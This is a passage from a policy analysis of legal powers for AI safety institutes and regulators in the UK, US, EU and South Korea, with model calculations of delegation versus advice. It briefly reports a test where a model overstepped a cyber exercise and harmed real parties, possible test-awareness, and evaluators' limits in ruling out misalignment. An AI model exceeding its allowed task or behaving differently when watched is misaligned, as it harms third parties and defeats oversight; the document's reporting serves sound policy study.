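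*Loper Bright* also applies only to federal law. State judges can choose how much to defer to state agencies on state AI laws, and Hawaii's supreme court has strongly criticised the federal ruling.

### Writing an express grant

Suppose Congress wanted an agency to decide which AI models are too dangerous to release. A short version of the clause might read:

> The Secretary shall by regulation define "high-hazard model". The definition shall cover any AI model that, in the Secretary's judgment, could materially help a person to kill more than 100 people. It shall not cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Secretary may prohibit the release of a high-hazard model until its developer has reduced this hazard as far as is reasonable. This section expires after six years.

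The first sentence is modeled on the nuclear safety law that the justices cited in *Loper Bright*. It makes the agency's definition binding within the limits that follow. If Congress had banned "high-hazard models" without authorizing the agency to define the term, judges would decide what it meant, with the agency as one of their advisers.

The phrase "in the Secretary's judgment" also has a precedent in a water pollution law. It leaves the agency to predict how dangerous a model is, so courts should defer to the agency as they did to the railway board. The Secretary would still need evidence and reasons. A court could overturn a definition that ignored the main safety tests, for example, or that treated two similar models differently without explanation.

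The third sentence limits the delegation set, and a court can easily enforce that limit. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a fixed threshold could eventually exempt dangerous models. Congress could let the Secretary lower the threshold after publishing evidence, but this would weaken the limit on delegation.

The fourth sentence states the strongest power explicitly because a general power to "regulate" models would invite the argument that defeated the tariffs, which was that Congress doesn't hide enormous powers in ordinary words. The references to 100 deaths and to reasonable reductions give courts a standard to apply, which should satisfy the test in *Consumers' Research*.

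The expiry date deals with Gorsuch's ratchet, because a Congress that regretted the grant could let it lapse. But developers would be less certain about the rules after six years, and a deadlocked Congress might let a useful power disappear.

The clause could slow a politically motivated change, though it can't make the Secretary independent. Congress could add a requirement that the Secretary obtain and publish a technical assessment before changing the definition, and explain any departure from the assessment. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind.

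The draft still doesn't define "release", so a judge would have to decide whether a company that uses a model only inside its own offices has released it. If Congress wants the agency to decide that, the first sentence should also tell the Secretary to define "release".

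## What AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office may decide

The British and American AI institutes have far less power than that draft clause describes. They test models that companies agree to show them and tell officials what they found. The European Commission can demand access to a model, restrict its sale and fine the company that made it. Its AI Office does most of this work, but the Commission makes the legal decisions.

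One way to compare these bodies is by what happens when a company refuses to cooperate. If the company can legally refuse a test, the body can only run voluntary tests and give advice. If the company risks a fine for withholding documents or a model, the body can get information against the company's will. The most powerful bodies can also keep a model off the market. However, an institute with no legal powers may know more about a model than the regulator that can ban it.

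### The UK institute tests by agreement

The UK government founded its AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute describes itself on its website as a research organisation with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, for example to find out how much a model could help with a cyberattack or whether the model could evade human control. It then reports to policymakers in the UK and allied countries.

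The institute can't insist on any of this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, explains that the institute isn't a regulator and that companies cooperate with it voluntarily. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that they will hand over new models before release, disclose incidents, or act when the institute thinks a model is less safe than they do. The MPs list ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of any statutory power to get access to models, require incident reports or halt a model's deployment.

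In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the UK's AI Security Institute binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government. She announced no such functions and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them.

A year later, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in a written statement on 12 October that ministers had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan 2026). The institute's scientists were by then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan argued that the government couldn't rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own products.

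A company that tells ministers its model is safe is offering cheap talk, in the sense used earlier. Independent tests replace some of that talk with evidence. But the company decides whether the tests take place, so the arrangement lasts only as long as it suits the company. The promises not to interfere that Baker, Gibbons and Murphy studied have the same weakness.

Suppose cooperation is worth 1 to a company at each release, because the institute finds flaws without charge and ministers are grateful. If the company values each release at 0.8 of the one before, all future cooperation is worth 4. If refusing a test ended the relationship, the company would lose 5, made up of 1 now and 4 later, which is enough to keep it cooperating on routine releases. It would still refuse if it expected to lose more than 5 from the delay after a bad result, so voluntary access is least reliable for the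 models that the government most needs to test.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on the same day as his statement, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little. The first four inspectors had thousands of mills to cover, but they had a statute to enforce, which the institute lacks.

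Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and gave the institute a larger role in shaping technical standards. On releases, he could only appeal to the companies. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes his appeal: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

### The letter to the prime minister

The institute's advice can still have political weight. On 29 November 2026, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister. The government published their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day, and Burnham read two passages from it to a parliamentary committee.

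The first passage concerned AI companies that use AI to build their next models. The directors saw evidence that this was speeding up development, but called it highly uncertain how far the process would go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. In the second passage, they warned that if nothing changes, AI could improve too quickly for people to keep it under control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these methods would work on more powerful systems.

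This is purely advice, since it binds nobody. The passages Burnham read out also contain no probabilities. The directors "believe" that AI could outpace human control, "though remain highly uncertain", which could mean they think the probability is 10% or 60%. Nobody could score such a forecast, and a minister who wanted to weigh the danger against the benefits of faster development would have to guess the probability.

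Publication gives the letter more force than a private briefing would have had. Other scientists can challenge it, and a government that ignores it will have to explain itself if something goes wrong. Burnham responded with four principles, which appear in the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*:

- People should be able to control AI at every level, notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
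- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, possibly based inside the companies, should check how developers manage risks.
- AI should serve the public good, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Besides the letter, Burnham cited conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which had told him that governments needed to intervene. The principles don't give the institute any new authority. He presented them as the start of a discussion that Britain would lead as president of the G20 in 2027.

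One way to put the third principle into law is to require independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed this in early December because he feared that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it regulated alone. His position is compatible with Burnham's if an international agreement requires the checks instead. Until there is such an agreement, the institute will continue testing by consent.

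*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith attributes the delays to regulatory friction. But the UK has no law on advanced models, so its 7% must have other causes, such as rules on data or commercial choices. The difference of only four percentage points between the UK and the EU is a better guide to what such a law might add.

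### A new clause in the cyber bill

The government has meanwhile proposed some binding powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water from cyberattacks. In his October statement, Narayan said ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill against AI risks, including by getting organisations to report near misses. The Cabinet Office said those risks include "loss of control", meaning AI systems that evade human oversight.

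The UK government tabled a new clause on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and a consultation with industry would follow.

Smith, a critic of the clause, reads it much more broadly. If an energy company relies on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier to an essential service, wherever it is based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and impose sanctions if it refused.

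These accounts are compatible, because the first describes why the government wants the clause and the second describes how a later government might use it. If much of the detail is left to secondary legislation, Parliament would be approving a delegation set whose limits ministers would set later. Reynolds's objection to mandatory testing also seems to apply to the clause as Smith reads it, since a foreign developer could respond by refusing to supply British energy companies.

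Neither account gives the new powers to the AI Security Institute, and on Smith's reading the government would hold them. The bill's existing reporting duties also bypass the institute. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) says that an organisation covered by the bill would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both would go to the relevant regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute would probably see the AI cases, but as an adviser to the bodies that received the reports.

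The bill was not yet law in early December. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

### The US center and three bills in Congress

The American counterpart, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and doesn't regulate companies. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, with an emphasis on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In May 2026, the center announced further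 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

These agreements can produce quick results. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's computer accounts. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But both sides wanted them fixed, and the repair took little effort, so the example is weak evidence of what a company would do if the center's findings warranted a delay of several months.

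In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of their safety tests. Because the requirement rested on an executive order, the next president could easily remove it, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

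Congress could provide a firmer basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in who gets to decide before the government has acted.

| Proposal | Who decides on a release | What happens if the government does nothing |
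|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | The developer can release the model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The government, which must approve an advanced model first | The developer has to wait |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | The developer can release the model, but is liable if its unintended actions harm third parties |

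The default matters here for the same reason it does with a veto. Suppose the regulator is short of staff and can examine only half of the advanced models on time. The MONITOR Act would keep the other half off the market, including the harmless ones, while the other two proposals would allow their release, including any dangerous ones. A Congress that fears accidents more than delay should prefer the MONITOR Act's default, but it will also need to pay for more evaluators.

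Trahan's revised bill would leave the most to developers because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator would have to make its case against each dangerous model without being able to cite requirements that the developer had failed to meet.

The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would involve the government most directly in the companies' work. It would place government evaluators inside them, much as Burnham suggested in Britain, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These measures would cover the danger that the British institute's directors described, which can arise while a company is still developing a model, before releasing it. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months.

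In each case the government would hold the power to block, and an expert who only evaluated models would still be an adviser. Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department would also keep it under the president's control, which *Trump v. Slaughter* now requires for most officials who exercise executive power. The existing center, which is also in that department, could do the evaluations, but its current agreements give it no authority to block anything.

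### What the European Commission can require

The EU's lawmakers settled most of these questions in the AI Act of 2024. The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not an independent agency, and under Article 3 every reference to the office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission entrusts that work to the office.

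Every company that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models to this category. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

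The Commission's powers to enforce these duties build on one another. For example, the AI Office might suspect that a new model could help attackers disable power grids.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the developer for its documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request or sends incomplete or misleading answers.

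If the documents don't settle the matter, Article 92 allows the office to test the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also investigate systemic risks directly in models in the stricter group. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

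If the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Before making a request, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

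Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and one with a turnover below €500 million could be fined up to €15 million. The company has a right to be heard before being fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

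This fits the definition of limited delegation fairly closely. Lawmakers listed the measures the Commission may take and capped the fines. The Commission chooses freely among those measures, and the courts check that it has stayed within the list. No minister in a member state can replace the Commission's decision with another.

The powers have gaps. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so a developer can release one as soon as it believes it has met its duties. The office should usually know that the model is coming, because a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold for systemic risk. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the office a safety report by the time of release. But a developer can still release the model to the public before the office finishes its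 tests.

The rules also apply to models that companies put on the European market. A developer that uses a model only internally, in ways that don't affect its customers or anybody's rights, is largely outside them. The Commission therefore has little power over a model that a company keeps to itself and uses to build the next one. It also cannot prevent a foreign developer from selling a model everywhere except in Europe.

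### What has applied since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Its powers to request information, test models, restrict them and impose fines started on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, didn't move these dates. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties apply to particular uses of AI, and national authorities enforce most of them. In its original proposal of November 2025, the Commission sought to let the AI Office supervise AI products whose maker also built the underlying model. That would widen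 the range of products the office oversees without adding to its powers over the models themselves.

The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. A case with a request for documents, a dialogue, an evaluation and a hearing would probably take longer, so it is too early to judge how strictly the Commission will use these powers. The threat of a fine may already have made developers more willing to answer informal questions, but outsiders can't easily observe this.

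### How the scientific panel raises an alarm

The AI Act separates expert advice from decisions most clearly in its provisions on the scientific panel. The Commission selects up to 60 experts for the panel based on their technical knowledge, and they must be independent of the companies that develop AI.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model the Commission has not yet placed in the stricter group meets the conditions for it. In the alert, the panel has to identify the developer's contact point, describe the facts and give its reasons.

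The Commission may then use its powers to look into the matter, after informing the AI Board, but Article 90 doesn't oblige it to. It can demand documents, order an evaluation or add the model to the stricter group. It can also do any of these without an alert, so the panel can neither veto an investigation nor start one itself.

The panel depends on the Commission for information too. If it needs documents from a developer, it must explain to the Commission why they are necessary, and the Commission decides whether to request them. Panel members can get access to a model if the Commission appoints them to evaluate it, but they then work on the Commission's behalf.

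A bare alert would have the same weakness as any yes-or-no recommendation. If the panel wanted an investigation at a credence of 10%, but the Commission wanted one only at 30% because it also worries about the burden on companies, the Commission might ignore alerts about models that deserved investigation.

The duty to give facts and reasons reduces this problem because the office can check them. The office can also combine an alert with information from the developer's own reports, and this independent evidence is a reason to leave the final decision with the Commission.

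The case is weaker if the Commission lacks the staff to follow up or has political reasons not to. For example, an investigation of a large American developer could complicate trade talks, and the panel cannot force the Commission to open one. The panel members' main protection against being ignored is the written record of their alert, which would embarrass the Commission if the model later caused the harm they had described.

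### An institute with a place in statute

South Korea combines features of the British and European arrangements. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives its AI safety institute a statutory basis, but the institute's job is research and testing. The science ministry holds the binding powers. It can investigate companies it suspects of breaking the Act and order them to stop or correct the violation.

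The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That sum is trivial for a large developer, so in practice the ministry relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with it. Establishing an institute by law makes it harder to abolish, but doesn't by itself bring it closer to having binding power.

### The powers side by side

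The table covers powers in force in early December 2026. It leaves out the British clause and the three American proposals.

| Body | Access to models | Power to demand information | Power to restrict release | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement, including before release | None | None | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement, including before release | None | None | None |
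| South Korea's science ministry, with its AI safety institute | The institute tests and studies models; the ministry can inspect a company it suspects of a violation | The ministry can demand material when it suspects a violation | The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation | Up to 30 million won |
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Can require access for an evaluation, including to source code | Can require documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but doesn't approve models in advance | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
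| EU scientific panel | Only if the Commission appoints its members to evaluate a model | Can ask the Commission to demand information | None; can send an alert | None |

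## Whether regulators should hand AI risk decisions to safety institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute can't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Several groups want to change that, either by giving the institute binding power or by creating a regulator to act on its findings. In theory, a regulator should hand over a graded decision, such as how strict safeguards must be, when the institute's bias is small relative to the regulator's uncertainty. Both are hard to estimate for AI, and the direction of the bias also matters.

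### When too little protection costs ten times as much

In the earlier examples, safeguards that were 0.1 too lenient did as much harm as those that were 0.1 too strict. If a technology could cause a catastrophe, a regulator would probably mind lenient mistakes more. Suppose it minds them ten times as much, and the right level is still equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the regulator sets safeguards at level a when the right level is θ, it loses (a − θ)² if a is too strict and 10(θ − a)² if a is too lenient.

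A regulator that decides alone then has an average loss of

a³/3 + 10(1 − a)³/3

The regulator's loss is lowest, at 0.192, when a = √10 × (1 − a), which gives a level of 0.76. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the regulator would choose 0.5.

Under full delegation, the regulator's loss is b² if the institute has a bias of b towards caution, as before, and 10b² if it has the same bias towards laxity. The regulator therefore does better by delegating than by deciding alone if the bias is no more than 0.44 towards caution or 0.14 towards laxity. Both limits shrink as the regulator learns more, falling to about 0.09 and 0.03 if it already knows the right level to within a range of 0.2.

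A regulator can use a cap to restrain a cautious institute or a floor to restrain a lax one. The table shows the regulator's average loss. For comparison, the average loss is 0.192 when the regulator decides alone.

| Bias | Cautious institute, no limits | Cautious institute, best cap | Lax institute, no limits | Lax institute, best floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.100 | 0.072 |
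| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.400 | 0.178 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.066 | 0.900 | 0.192 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.104 | 1.600 | 0.192 |

At a bias of 0.1, the best cap is 0.97, which hardly restricts the institute, while the best floor is 0.32. A regulator that doesn't know which way its institute is biased should therefore set the floor first.

All these figures compare delegation with deciding alone, not with asking for advice. Including advice requires an assumption about how the institute weighs its own errors. Suppose it dislikes errors equally in both directions and has a bias of 0.1. With the best single report, the regulator's loss is 0.022 if the institute is cautious and 0.170 if it is lax, so delegation is still better in both cases. The lax institute can credibly say only whether the right level is above or below 0.96. A regulator that receives a vague report sets a cautious level near the top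 of the range, which gives a lax institute a strong reason to understate the danger.

### How little evaluators can rule out

The calculation assumes that the institute knows the right level of safeguards. Recent work by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, suggests that nobody is close to knowing it.

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. It judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. But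 they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their work as relatively lightweight. METR had greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of that evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained unsure what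 to make of it.

Capabilities should be easier to measure than goals, but they can exceed what the tests can measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

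Government testers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the British institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic also disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they could tell they were being tested. A regulator would want stricter safeguards in the second case, but it can't find out which explanation is right just by asking for more of the same tests.

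Expert estimates of AI risk vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave about 2%. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. It was 10% when the question asked about the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI. This narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so some of the spread comes from the wording of the questions. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, finds continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are.

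### Why rough knowledge favours asking

An institute that knows little can still be useful, but its limited knowledge changes how asking it for advice compares with delegating the decision to it. Suppose the institute's tests show only whether the right level is in the lower or upper half of the scale. The regulator still thinks lenient mistakes are ten times as bad as strict ones, while the institute thinks they are thirty times as bad.

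With the institute's information, the regulator would set 0.38 for the lower half and 0.88 for the upper half. The institute would set 0.42 and 0.92, so a threefold disagreement about the harm of lenient mistakes produces a bias of only about 0.04. If the regulator delegates, its average loss is 0.053.

If the regulator asks the institute for advice, the regulator's loss is 0.048, because the institute has no reason to lie. When the level is in the lower half, the institute wants 0.42. Telling the truth leads to 0.38, while lying leads to 0.88, which is much further from what it wants. The same holds for a laxer institute, which thinks lenient mistakes are only about three times as bad. That institute would set 0.32 and 0.82, so the regulator's loss is 0.059 if it delegates and 0.048 if it asks.

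Ivanov's point about less-informed experts applies to safety institutes, even though nobody limited their knowledge on purpose. While tests give only rough answers, a regulator can ask an institute for those answers and lose little if it exaggerates. If the tests become precise and the institute still has a fixed bias, Dessein's argument for delegating the decision becomes stronger.

In this example, the regulator loses 0.192 without an institute. Getting the test results reduces that loss by 0.144, while the choice between asking the cautious institute for advice and delegating to it changes the loss by only about 0.005. So a government should consider how a proposal would affect access to AI models before considering who gets the final say.

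### Pressures towards caution and laxity

Nobody has measured the bias of an AI safety institute. The example suggests that the bias may be small if it comes only from honest disagreement about how harmful accidents are, but institutes also have interests of their own.

Some influences push safety institutes towards caution. The public would blame an institute for an accident involving a model it had approved, but would rarely notice the medicines or cheaper services lost to an unnecessary delay. Recruitment may have a similar effect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has attracted leading technical staff although it pays less than the private sector. People who accept lower pay to study the dangers of AI probably worry about them more than most officials do.

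Dependence on developers biases an institute in the other direction, because an institute that could lose access to models after a harsh verdict has a reason to soften it. ITPro's *Reports* quotes Narayan as saying it was "really, really unique" that Britain saw advanced models before release. An institute whose minister values this access so highly may hesitate to risk it.

METR's agreements with Anthropic show how much control a developer can have over what an evaluator publishes. For an unpaid evaluation published in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit. Anthropic could veto the October review, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions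 about risk, and the October review was unflattering. That is some evidence against capture, but outsiders couldn't tell if an evaluator had softened its views before writing the first draft.

Staff also move between AI companies and the institutes that test them. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, from OpenAI. Such people know where to look for problems, but they may also have friends at the companies they test, or hope to work there again. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

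The problem extends to people who advise ministers and fund research. In a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), committee chair Chi Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford's new lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford had been the prime minister's AI adviser and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

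Ministers have their own aims, and can use the institute's budget and appointments to promote them. In October, Narayan called public safety a "non-negotiable priority", but he also wants AI to make British businesses more productive. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British firms that test and certify AI systems, an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That would give the institute an interest in those firms' success, which might be good for testing but awkward if their customers wanted easier tests.

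These pressures won't necessarily cancel out, and in the ten-to-one example a small bias towards laxity does much more harm than the same bias towards caution. Parliament could reduce one of the main causes of laxity by letting a public body compel access. It could also require staff to wait before taking jobs at companies they have tested.

A regulator could check whether an institute's dependence on developers for access biases its verdicts by comparing its verdicts on open-weight and closed models. The institute can download open-weight models without their developers' permission, but needs permission to test closed models before release. If it is consistently harsher about open models than about closed models that do equally well on the same dangerous tasks, fear of losing access may be affecting its judgement. The comparison would have to allow for real differences, such as how hard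 it is to withdraw an open model once people have copies.

### Releasing or blocking a model

When the only options are to release or block a model, a regulator with no evidence of its own does at least as well by asking a safety institute for advice as by letting it decide. This holds as long as they avoid what economists call babbling, where the advice carries no information and the regulator ignores it.

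Suppose blocking a safe model does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 10. The regulator should block when the chance of danger is above 1/11, or about 9%. An institute that puts the harm of releasing a dangerous model at 30 wants to block above 1/31, or about 3%. As far as the regulator knows, the institute's estimate of the chance of danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20%. A recommendation to block then implies an average estimate of 11.6%, so the regulator follows it, and asking for advice gives the same result as delegating.

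If the credence could only be between 0 and 10%, the same recommendation to block would imply an average credence of 6.6%. A regulator that had asked for advice would ignore it and allow the model. If the regulator had delegated the decision instead, the institute would block about two-thirds of models, and the regulator would lose 0.18 on average compared with allowing them all.

Choosing whose credence to use may matter more than the institute's values. The tournament medians of 2% and 12% are on opposite sides of the regulator's 9% threshold. Those forecasts covered all AI until 2100, so they don't measure the danger of one model, but if forecasters disagreed similarly about a single model, the choice between their credences would decide whether it was released. A regulator should therefore ask an institute for its credence and the reasons behind it as well as its recommendation. The institute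 could still exaggerate, but other scientists could challenge its reasons.

A fixed trigger still requires judgement. If a law required a regulator to block every model that crossed an early warning threshold, the dispute would be over whether a model had crossed it, a question METR left open for Anthropic's July models. The legislature would also need to decide whether to block a model when the evidence was unclear.

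Rogoff's argument is a better reason to take release decisions away from ministers, since developers may invest less in safety if they expect ministers to give in once the public is eager for a product. But the independent decision-maker could be a regulator that takes advice from the institute.

### Four proposals for Britain

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. In their November 2026 report, they write that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The first of the ten gaps they list is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds.

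This fits the theory well. Parliament would set the limits, the regulator would decide within them, and the institute's bias would affect decisions only through its advice. The regulator could also combine that advice with companies' reports and other experts' findings, if it had enough technical staff. If it merely copied the institute's recommendations, it would in effect delegate the decision and leave the public unsure whom to hold responsible.

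The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, reached a similar conclusion in July. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the group wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm. The power to set conditions would give the regulator options between release and blocking, such as allowing a model only for vetted users or requiring more monitoring. With more than two options, a safety institute's findings can be more useful than a yes or no, but Dessein's case for delegating also becomes relevant again.

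Others favour new powers but specify the institute's role in less detail. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie argues that the existing institute can't replace such regulation because it can only advise.

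The campaign group ControlAI would turn the institute itself into the regulator. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations.
- Large data centres would need one to operate, and would have to check who their customers were.
- Companies building applications on a licensed model would need one too, with automatic approval if they didn't make the model significantly more capable.

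An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. A Scientific Advisory Group would advise it.

Licensing would remove one reason for the institute to be lax, which is its dependence on voluntary access. The new regulator might become more cautious, because it would share the blame for accidents involving models it had licensed. In the ten-to-one example, full delegation still beats deciding alone even when that caution is fairly large. So ControlAI's plan may suit graded decisions better than people worried about biased regulators would expect. For decisions to release or block a model, asking the institute for advice would work at least as well as delegating to it.

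The plan limits the regulator less than it limits companies. It would ban AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and systems that improve other AI systems. These bans in effect set a minimum level of safeguards, and the second would forbid something leading companies already do. The plan sets no comparable maximum, and the board would define its own licensing thresholds. A legislature that adopted the plan should at least set the range within which the board could change those thresholds.

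The board's membership would also determine whether this was delegation to experts. The institute's scientists would make the decisions if they controlled the board, but they would be advisers again if ministers filled it with other people, even though the body making the decisions carried the institute's name.

Other writers would limit evaluators to research and advice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute develop shared testing tools, help set requirements for the firms that test critical systems, and study unsolved problems such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. Their plan would make the institute less dependent on early access to models, but wouldn't give anybody the power to stop a dangerous release.

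In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might escape human control, and companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then form their own views and judge whether the evaluators did good work.

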